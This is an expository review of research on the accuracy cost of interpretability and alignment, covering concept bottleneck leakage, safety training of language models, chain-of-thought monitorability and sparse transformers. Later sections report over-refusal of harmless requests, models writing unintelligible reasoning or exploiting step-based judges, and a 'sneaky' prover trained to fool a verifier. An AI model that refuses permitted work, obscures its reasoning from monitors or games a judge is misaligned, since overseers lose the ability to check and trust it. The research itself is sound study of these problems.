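|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches 33 pixels wide, the scores contain about as much information about the species as the worker's marks. Most of the additional information came from outside the patch, such as from other parts of the bird.

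The 29-point drop probably overstates the leakage. The patch-based network also detected the concepts less well, and it differs from the other network in more than the size of its view. The restriction is stricter than people would ask for, since a person judges a bird's size or shape by looking at the whole bird. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the experiment as evidence of where the information enters, without claiming an exact division.

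A network that relies on a small patch can still rely on the wrong one. After training on the species labels, the score for a body concept was highest near the correct part of the body only 18% of the time, compared with 80% for head concepts. The head is the best guide to the species, so the network used it in place of the chest and wings. Training on the worker's marks raised the figure to 46% for body concepts and lowered it to 59% for head concepts.

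Concept embedding models had a related problem. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept refers to changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale. Someone reading the scores would not learn why the prediction had changed.

The 37.5% figure is not a firm upper limit. A single worker made each mark, sometimes for a part of the bird that the photograph doesn't show, and a yes-or-no mark leaves out the exact shade and proportions that a network can detect. Saralajew and colleagues therefore call the figure a reference band. A model that scores 50% may be detecting the listed attributes more accurately than the workers recorded them.

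Some leakage may also be legitimate. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that when a list of concepts is incomplete, a model may need other information to be accurate and to respond well to corrections, as long as that information stays in its proper place. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and ask only that researchers find out where the accuracy comes from before crediting the concepts.

Leaked information raises the same dispute as non-robust features, the patterns people can't see. A bird's overall proportions are real evidence of its species even if nobody put them on the list of concepts. Removing the leaked information deprives the model of that evidence, but keeping it leaves the model's stated reasons incomplete.

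### Smaller losses in 2026

Tapli and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by using an ordinary classifier as a teacher. They first trained a linear classifier on the network's description of each picture. They then trained a concept model's label predictor to match both the correct label and the teacher's probabilities for all classes. Those probabilities show which wrong answers are nearly right, which gives the label predictor more to learn from.

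| Dataset | Concept model alone | Concept model with a teacher | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

The teacher recovered about a third of the loss on the ImageNet classes and about an eighth on Places365. A stronger image network helped more. On the ImageNet classes, the best combination reached 96.14% with concepts and 96.56% without, a loss of 0.42 points. Tapli and colleagues warn that someone still has to check these models for leakage. This matters because their non-linear model, which scored near 60% with meaningless words, was trained with the same teacher.

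Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, replaced the list of scores with ordinary sentences. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each picture, a program removes the names of classes and broader groups, and a separate text classifier predicts the label from the remaining text. The classifier correctly labeled 76.9% of images in CUB and 73.9% in ImageNet. The best concept models in the paper's comparison, which use stronger image networks, reached 86.7% and 83.7%.

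Cagliyan and colleagues call their method leakage-free by construction because the classifier receives only words. This does prevent information from being hidden in decimals or passed through side paths. But the model that writes the descriptions receives the whole picture. If it recognises a species, it could mention attributes that are typical of the species but not visible, much as networks did with the species labels on CUB. Removing the species name from the text would not prevent this.

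### Networks trained to look where people look

Another method lets the network use anything in the picture but encourages it to rely on the parts that people find important. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) did this with maps of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures, made by people marking the parts that help them recognise the object. People often marked the faces of animals and the wheels and fronts of cars.

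Their method, the neural harmonizer, computes how strongly the network's answer depends on each pixel and compares the result with the human map at fine and coarse scales. Differences add to the loss. The loss also includes the usual term for wrong labels, and developers choose how much weight each term gets.

Linsley and colleagues compared a harmonised network with an adversarially trained one of nearly the same design. The harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet, but smaller changes to the picture fooled it, with an average overall size of 14.69 compared with 23.95 for the adversarially trained network. Each search for such a change took only three steps, so both sizes are probably too high. In a follow-up, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues reported that harmonised networks, unlike adversarially trained ones, keep their ImageNet accuracy.

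Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every change within ε, which makes many predictive patterns unusable. Harmonising changes which parts of an image a network relies on but doesn't rule out any patterns, so the network can still use a faint one if it lies on the monkey's face. The harmonised network's accuracy therefore doesn't show that people could recognise everything it uses. But the changes that fooled it fell mainly on parts that people find important, so a person would be more likely to notice them.

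Networks have not come to agree with people in this way just by becoming more accurate. Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks and found that it generally took larger changes to an image to fool those that were more accurate on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.70). The most accurate network, at 89.6%, was about as hard to fool as the adversarially trained networks and about 22% more accurate. But as accuracy rose, the changes that fooled the networks matched the human maps less well (a correlation of −0.53). Developers can thus gain some robustness just by making networks more accurate, but those networks depend less on the parts of a picture that people use.

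How well a vision model's similarity to people predicts its robustness also depends on how similarity is measured. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the robust accuracy of 118 vision models with their results on 106 tests. Some tests measure how closely a model's internal activity matches recordings from primate brains, and others measure whether it makes the same choices as people. Average similarity to brain activity accounted for at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour for at most 7.1%. A few individual tests predicted robustness much better, especially those that measure whether a model recognises objects by shape or texture. These are correlations among existing models, so they don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to rely on shape.

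### When named concepts help and when they hurt

Concepts help most when there are few examples. On knee x-rays, a concept model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues explained this with a simple case in which d input numbers determine k concepts, the concepts determine the label, and both relations are linear with some noise. As the number of examples grows, the concept model's error beyond the unavoidable minimum, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

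$$\frac{k/d+r}{1+r}$$

where r is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, and concept noise a tenth as large as label noise, this is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1, or one tenth. The ordinary model has to learn 1,000 weights from noisy labels. The concept model learns only ten from them and gets the rest from the cleaner concept labels.

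The advantage requires a radiologist to add ten labels to each x-ray, and it depends on a complete list of concepts. On bird images, the concept models had no comparable advantage when trained on less data.

Concepts can also help when the test pictures differ from the training pictures. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, and for testing they changed which background went with which species. The ordinary network's accuracy was 37.3%, compared with 51.8% for the jointly trained concept model. Many species share a wing colour, so that concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the network has less reason to associate it with any of them. The test was designed to lower the accuracy of models that rely on backgrounds, and Koh and colleagues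 do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection. Hoak and colleagues cite some wider support from a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in which models more aligned with people performed better when the data shifted.

Skirzyński and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew the true rule and could change one condition at a time. In one task, a model had to decide from an image of handwritten digits whether a completed Sudoku grid was valid. The concepts were the puzzle's 27 rules, one for each row, column and block, all of which must hold for a grid to be valid. The researchers generated 1,000 grids and let each model leave uncertain ones to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the grids it did decide. The ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of the grids. The concept model decided 79.8%, probably because it could learn each rule separately,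 while the ordinary network had to learn the whole task at once.

Even here, small errors in the concepts add up. If each of 27 concepts is independently wrong 1% of the time, 24% of grids contain at least one error. At 3%, 56% do. Lowering the resolution of the images made the concept detectors only a few points less accurate, but the share of grids that the concept model could decide fell to 58.8%.

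An incomplete list of concepts lowered accuracy in their other task, which was to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types. An ordinary network reached 88%. A concept model with the right seven concepts reached 84.5% on its own and 92.0% after the researchers corrected every concept. They then replaced the general concept of foot shape with the six specific kinds of foot that occurred in the training pictures. Four in ten test robots had kinds of feet that weren't on the list. The concept model's accuracy fell to 77.6% on its own and 85.7% after full correction, both below the ordinary network's 88%.

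A side path partly made up for the missing concept. With the incomplete list, a concept embedding model reached 85.8% accuracy before any corrections, about eight points more than the plain concept model. Its side information included the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form its label predictor could hardly use, having seen only familiar feet.

Results were worse still when a vision-language model labelled the concepts. The plain concept model reached 71.9% accuracy, and correcting all its concepts lowered this to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues found that accuracy fell by a similar amount when they only rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This changes no concept but removes any information in the decimals, so the model had been relying on leakage.

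Benchmark accuracy also doesn't measure how well people make decisions with a model's help. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 people on two tasks. In one, people tried to spot fraudulent emails, either alone or with help from a concept model that was right on 80% of the emails. People working alone were right 76% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 81%, and those who also saw its concepts reached 83%, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of those who saw only the answer. Across both tasks, seeing the concepts helped more than seeing the answer alone only when people found the task hard, could easily recognise the concepts, and tried changing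 them.

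## From 2021: the alignment tax measured in language models

A language model learns to predict text, and its developers then train or instruct it to behave as people want. Robust training and named concepts restrict the evidence an image classifier may use, whereas most language model alignment restricts what the model writes, so its test scores can fall for reasons unrelated to lost evidence. Researchers have measured these losses, and some gains, since 2021.

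### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues first tried a very mild method, putting the same prompt before every request. The prompt was about 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without it. On two sets of programming problems, small models wrote worse code with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, wrote better code. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt. The format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so this loss is weak evidence of an alignment tax.

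A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models kept whatever programming skill they had. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt probably confused the models. They cautioned that more intensive methods could reduce performance more.

Ouyang and colleagues used a more intensive method to turn GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers from models. The researchers trained a separate model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 so that its answers would be predicted to rank highly. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning on its own left the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French into English.

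They repaired much of the loss by having the model keep practising on the text it had first learned from. Training then tried to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\pi(z)\right]$$

where x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the answer's predicted rating. The model in training gives text a probability π, and the model from before reinforcement learning gives it π₀, so the term with β penalises drifting away from earlier behaviour. The last term rewards the model for still predicting passages z from GPT-3's original training text.

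When training included eight passages of the original training text for every new answer, the losses shrank on all the tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still lagged on DROP, on one version of SQuAD, and on translation. Raising β instead of adding old text lowered the ratings considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP or SQuAD. Adding old text hardly affected the ratings, so the model did not have to read or translate less well to give answers people preferred. Reinforcement learning with the old text included took 1.6% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

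### Why a score can fall

InstructGPT's performance losses look like forgetting, in which training for one behaviour disturbs parameters that other skills depend on. Nobody wants this side effect, and a better training method can avoid it.

A score can also fall because the model refuses to answer. Developers intend a model to refuse harmful requests, but it may refuse harmless ones too. If a benchmark marks refusals as wrong answers, the lower score looks like lost ability even if the model could have answered correctly.

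Finally, people may have forbidden the model to use information that would have helped it. Better training can't recover the lost points unless the model finds the same information in a permitted form. Only this cause matches what happens in a robust classifier.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and training them to do this makes them much better at mathematics and science. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested how safety training affects that ability. They trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, going through the set five times. In one version, each response was a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a refusal. In the other, called SafeChain, the responses included long chains of thought about why a request was unsafe. The accuracy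 figures below average two mathematics tests and one science test.

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals made the model safe but less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason. The 1,000 copies of the same brief chain of thought probably taught it to stop reasoning at length, whatever the question. The accuracy scores can't rule out that it also refused some of the mathematics questions.

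SafeChain training lowered the model's score by 7.1 points, and the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models, using only the science test. One of them, LIMO, lost 8.1 points after SafeChain training, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO became no safer, its lost capability can't have been a tradeoff for safety.

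The other, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only 1.0 point with SafeChain. A larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, and Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data reduce a model's accuracy less when they resemble its own writing. But the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Keeping safety updates away from other skills

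If much of the tax is forgetting, a method that protects other skills during safety training should reduce it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, and training normally moves the parameters the opposite way. They compute one gradient from examples of helpful answers and one from examples of truthful answers. They then remove from the safety gradient g whatever part of it lies along these directions:

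$$\tilde g = g - U U^{\top} g$$

The columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the protected directions.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the safety gradient is (3, 4), and the gradient of the loss on general skills is (−1, 0). An ordinary training step of size 0.01 changes the parameters by (−0.03, −0.04), which lowers the safety loss by about 0.25 and raises the general loss by 0.03. Projection removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general gradient, leaving (0, 4). The step becomes (0, −0.04), which lowers the safety loss by only 0.16 but leaves the general loss unchanged. The calculation holds only for small steps. The protected directions also shift as the parameters change, so the researchers recompute them regularly.

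If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the projection would leave no safety update. The weak features in the artificial task from 2018 create this conflict, because putting more weight on them raises ordinary accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. The method can therefore work well only if safety and the protected skills depend on largely separate changes to the model.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after two stages of safety training.

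| Test | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After projected safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |

Projection removed nearly all of the 12.4-point loss in following instructions, and the model was slightly better at resisting harmful requests, but its general knowledge declined more than under ordinary training. The method protects the skills that developers provide examples of, and other skills may still get worse. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it recovered 14.4 of the 24.0 points lost in following instructions, while the score for resisting harmful requests fell from 99.87 to 94.48.

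Older remedies reduced safety much more. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after training brought Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score back to 60.44, but its score for resisting harmful requests dropped to 73.44. Mixing in general training data produced scores of 56.93 for instruction-following and 73.16 for resistance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison by Lin and colleagues in which averaging was the best remedy for the losses from training with human feedback. A remedy can score well on general benchmarks partly because it undoes the alignment.

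Projection also takes extra compute. In one comparison, ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes, and mixing in general data 4 hours 5 minutes. Other researchers freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they train for safety, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

### Refusals that ability tests miss

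*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning. It removes part of the safety gradient only when that gradient works against reasoning, and it trains on mathematics and code at the same time. A grading model rewards the reasoning model for checking whether a request is harmful, writing nothing malicious, giving an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offering safe advice.

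The average safety score of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters rose from 51.7% to 99.0% across two sets of tests. Its average score on mathematics, code and general knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, an alignment tax of 0.7 points by the usual definition.

The researchers also found that the model's refusal rate for harmless requests that look harmful rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. When they added harmless requests to the training and rewarded useful answers to them, the rate fell to 22.3%, but safety dropped to 96.1%. The safety scores in their tables suggest that the 0.7-point tax is for the uncorrected model, which refused almost half of these requests. Ordinary requests would be refused far less often, because the test requests were chosen to be confusing. Still, someone asking an innocent question about poisons would find the model much less useful, and mathematics tests would not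 detect this.

Refusing seems to be fairly separate from a model's other abilities. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction from a model's internal activity disables refusals and leaves most capabilities intact. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) later used this method to make unaligned versions of four open models for comparison. If refusing is separate in this way, developers can change how often a model refuses without retraining it to do mathematics.

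### Aligned models that score higher

Several studies have reported a negative tax. According to Canale's summary of an early study, training on human feedback somewhat reduced the ability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion on tests without worked examples. This agreed with the prompt experiments and suggested that the tax might disappear as models grew.

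Later results don't show such a clear trend. Huang and colleagues found large losses at 32 billion parameters. With SAVeR², the average ability score rose by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 at 7 billion, and rose by 0.5 at 14 billion. At 671 billion, the score for general knowledge fell by 1.3 points. The gains may come from extra training in mathematics and code that the original models didn't get.

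Differences this small may also be due to chance. One of the mathematics tests has 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The best-known example of a negative tax comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to judge solutions by their final answers and another to judge each step, using people's verdicts. Each model then picked the most promising of many attempted solutions to each problem. The model that judged steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the other. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because the better method also favours reasoning that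 people endorse.

The step labels added information by marking where a mistake occurred, which a wrong final answer alone doesn't show. Radiologists' labels helped the x-ray models in much the same way.

Later work upheld the result only in part. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards while developing its reasoning model R1, released in 2025. It found them useful for ranking finished solutions but listed them among its unsuccessful attempts at training, because steps are hard to define and check and a model can learn to exploit the judge. DeepSeek instead trained R1 to reason using rewards based on fixed rules. Sun, Liu and colleagues also reward mathematics by the final answer. So the result hasn't become a general reason to expect that endorsed reasoning performs better.

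### The effort needed for a fixed level of safety

Most of these comparisons let safety and ability change together. Canale set safety targets in advance and published the analysis plan before collecting the results. For Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale counted how many training examples each needed to reach a target, such as choosing the false answer on no more than 10% of questions. General knowledge could fall by at most two points, so the study limits the loss of ability rather than measuring it.

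The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions, such as a wish for power, grew roughly as N^0.48, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute. For false answers, the compute hardly changed with size, partly because larger models started closer to the target. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the estimated exponent was 0.89, which was too uncertain to show whether compute grows more slowly than model size. The exponents for false answers and dispositions rose towards 1 among the largest models, so the compute needed to correct them may not keep growing more slowly than model size.

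The smallest model reached the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions, because it lost too much general knowledge in the other five. Its tax at this level of safety was usually more than two points.

### Information that people rule out

Most of the measured tax is forgetting or refusal, and experiments on robust classifiers are a poor guide to either. The general benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, and safety training doesn't stop a model from using anything it needs for those skills. The definition in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reflects this by counting any drop on benchmarks unrelated to the alignment data as forgetting.

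Removing documents from the training data is closer to what happens in a robust classifier. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Ngo and colleagues filtered out documents associated with harmful phrases. Their model wrote less harmful text but was slightly worse at predicting language. Ouyang and colleagues also cite evidence that efforts to make models less toxic can make them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudicial correlations in the training data.

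Canale's correction for sycophancy resembles adversarial training even more closely. In each example, a person states a view before asking a question, and the model learns to answer as if the person had not stated it. People have decided that the view should not affect the answer, just as they decide that small pixel changes should not. But a user's view can be good evidence, for instance when a doctor asks about a symptom. A model that ignored it would sometimes be less accurate, and Canale's limit on lost knowledge couldn't detect this because its test questions don't include anyone's opinion.

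Canale also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers adversarially trained language models to recognise spam. The attack searches for a string of text that changes the model's answer when added to a message. All 16 training runs cut the attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping accuracy on ordinary messages within two points of its starting value. The defence took about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. These runs used the same kind of attack for training and testing, and training against a weaker kind never reached the target.

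Robust image classifiers trained on the original photographs alone lose about eight points. The difference may arise because they have to ignore faint patterns that help predict the label, whereas the spam classifier has to ignore an attacker's string, which seldom appears in real messages and probably reveals little about whether they are spam.

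## From 2024: the cost of keeping a capable model's reasoning readable

Safety training mostly leaves a language model free to solve a problem however it can. Requiring its reasoning to be readable is stricter, because this limits the steps it can use to reach an answer. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much this requirement lowers accuracy and how much compute it adds.

### Why readable working is a demand for human concepts

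A reasoning model with readable working has to get from question to answer through steps that people understand, even on problems they couldn't solve themselves. Researchers could list the traits of birds, but nobody could list in advance every idea a model needs for writing software or proving theorems. The requirement is therefore looser, and the model may use any step that a person can follow. The quickest route to an answer may still include steps that people can't follow. A robust image classifier with ten classes gives up some faint patterns that people can't see, while a model more capable than its readers might have to give up whole ways of solving problems that people have no words for.

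For several years, keeping reasoning readable barely reduced models' performance, because of how language models work. Most are transformers, which pass each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. The stack limits how many calculations can follow one another before the next token, so on a harder problem the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argued that this forces models to write out difficult reasoning. Because models learned to write from human text, that reasoning is mostly in ordinary language. The paper called this a unique opportunity for safety, since people can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave.

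But if training rewards only the final answer, a clear derivation and a string of private abbreviations earn the same reward.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate but began to solve each problem in several ways. Later its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

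The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors reliably judged solutions the model wrote before the training, but they were slower and made more mistakes on those it wrote afterward, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised getting high scores from the verifier in two roles, a helpful one in which it had to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" one in which it had to write wrong ones. The next round's verifier learned from both kinds of solution. The sneaky role is like the search for the worst change in adversarial training, because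 it supplies the examples most likely to fool the current verifier.

For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. If V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch, the reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the verifier gives a helpful prover's four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The first solution gets a reward of −1.5 if it is wrong, and the second gets 0.5 if it is right. The third gets −1 even if it is right, because its score is below average. Training therefore discourages correct solutions that the verifier scores below average, which is one way the requirement can lower accuracy. A reward that put correctness first made training less stable.

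After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. The prover was substantially more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax, a term from their co-author Jan Leike.

The outcome depended on how much weaker the verifier was. Training worked when the verifier had between 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's compute. With 0.01%, the prover was weak and its solutions were hard to follow, perhaps because such a small verifier couldn't check them. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The researchers couldn't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

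Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training method. The prover's accuracy in the helpful role fell towards the end of each round, possibly because one set of parameters had to learn both roles. The same text also had to serve as both the model's working and its proof. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the two, so that one model works in whatever way is most accurate and a second turns the result into a clear proof. They think this might lose little or no accuracy. A reader could then check that the answer is right, as with a proof checked by computer, but wouldn't learn how the first model found it. Checking the answer is enough for a mathematics problem, but someone who wants to know why a model deleted a file needs to know how it reached that decision.

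### The compute cost of a readable chain of thought

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures the cost of leaving the chain of thought alone and choosing a model that is easier to follow. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint in the question influenced its answer. OpenAI used 13 evaluations and scored the monitor by multiplying the share of cases it flags when the behaviour occurred by the share it clears when the behaviour didn't. A monitor that flags 90% of the first group and clears 80% of the second scores 0.72.

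The researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which set how much it wrote before answering. Models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote more. A small model that reasoned at length could match the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more calculation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

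The small model needs more compute to reach the same answers. Suppose the large model uses 10 units of compute per token and writes 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units in total. A model a fifth of its size uses 2 units per token, but if it has to write 10,000 tokens, it uses 20,000 units. With those 20,000 units, the large model could have written twice as much, which would have made it more capable. OpenAI found that choosing the small model gave up a little capability for much better monitorability, and calls this a monitorability tax.

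OpenAI trained each model only once, and one mid-sized model didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain. The ability tests also resembled the training tasks. The comparison leaves out waiting time, which could matter more to customers than compute if the small model has to write ten times as much.

A developer may also be able to train a model to write a more informative chain of thought. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains the model to keep information about its eventual output in the text, without specifying what a monitor will look for. The method largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example after training that compressed their reasoning. In models that hadn't lost it, the method helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. If this training takes little compute and doesn't make the model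 less capable, it could be a less expensive alternative to using a smaller model.

### Networks with most weights at zero

A chain of thought shows what a model writes, but not the calculations that produce each token. These calculations are very hard to follow in an ordinary network, because each neuron connects to thousands of others and often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are zero. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

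The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for each task is what remained after removing as much of the network as possible while keeping performance above a fixed level. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another records which mark opened it, and a later layer copies that mark to the end.

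Gao and colleagues compared a model's ability, measured by how well it predicts code, with its readability, measured by the average number of connections in a circuit. In a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network improves this tradeoff, so a developer can have more of either quality without losing any of the other. When the researchers enlarged a network but kept the same number of nonzero weights, both ability and readability improved. The larger network has more places to put those weights, and each neuron has fewer connections.

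However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better engineering could reduce this, since many neurons stop being useful during training and the software still does much of the computation that a full network would require. But Gao and colleagues think these sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones or to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas leading language models have many billions.

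One sparse model determined how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A small readable model can therefore help people find faults in an ordinary one, which might allow developers to learn from sparse models without deploying them. The researchers also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with a translation between their internal states, and used the sparse models to change specific behaviours of the ordinary one. They call these results preliminary.

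*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. It is unknown whether this will work for difficult tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. If so, no amount of compute would make a readable model equally capable.

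### Language models with named concepts

Other developers leave the network dense and make it express its predictions in terms of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such a model classifies texts as accurately as an ordinary one. Writing text is a harder test because the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to do this. A program first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient descent" and "Mediterranean cuisine". Before each prediction, the model rebuilds its internal state h as a sum:

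$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here k̂ is the part from the labelled concepts, û is the part from concepts the model learned on its own during training, and ε is the remainder. The final step that turns h into a prediction is linear, so you can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares models with and without the concept module at equal training compute, across two types of language model and a thousandfold range of compute. The models with the module predicted text slightly less well, and the gap stayed about the same as compute grew. Even a small gap can take a fair amount of compute to close. If a model's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, and the concept module raises the loss by 1%, the developer would need about 22% more compute (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22) to make up the difference,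 whatever the model's size.

The comparison with other companies' models is less informative. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of those models' average score, although they used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives averages over all seven benchmarks and over the five that don't test mathematics.

| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average, all seven tests | Average without mathematics |
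|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling-8B beats two of the models across all seven tests but comes last when mathematics is excluded. The technical paper, also titled *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), mentions a late stage of training on text with extra code and mathematics, which probably explains the model's lead over those two. Differences in data and compute therefore make it hard to isolate the effect of the concepts, and the matched models are much better evidence.

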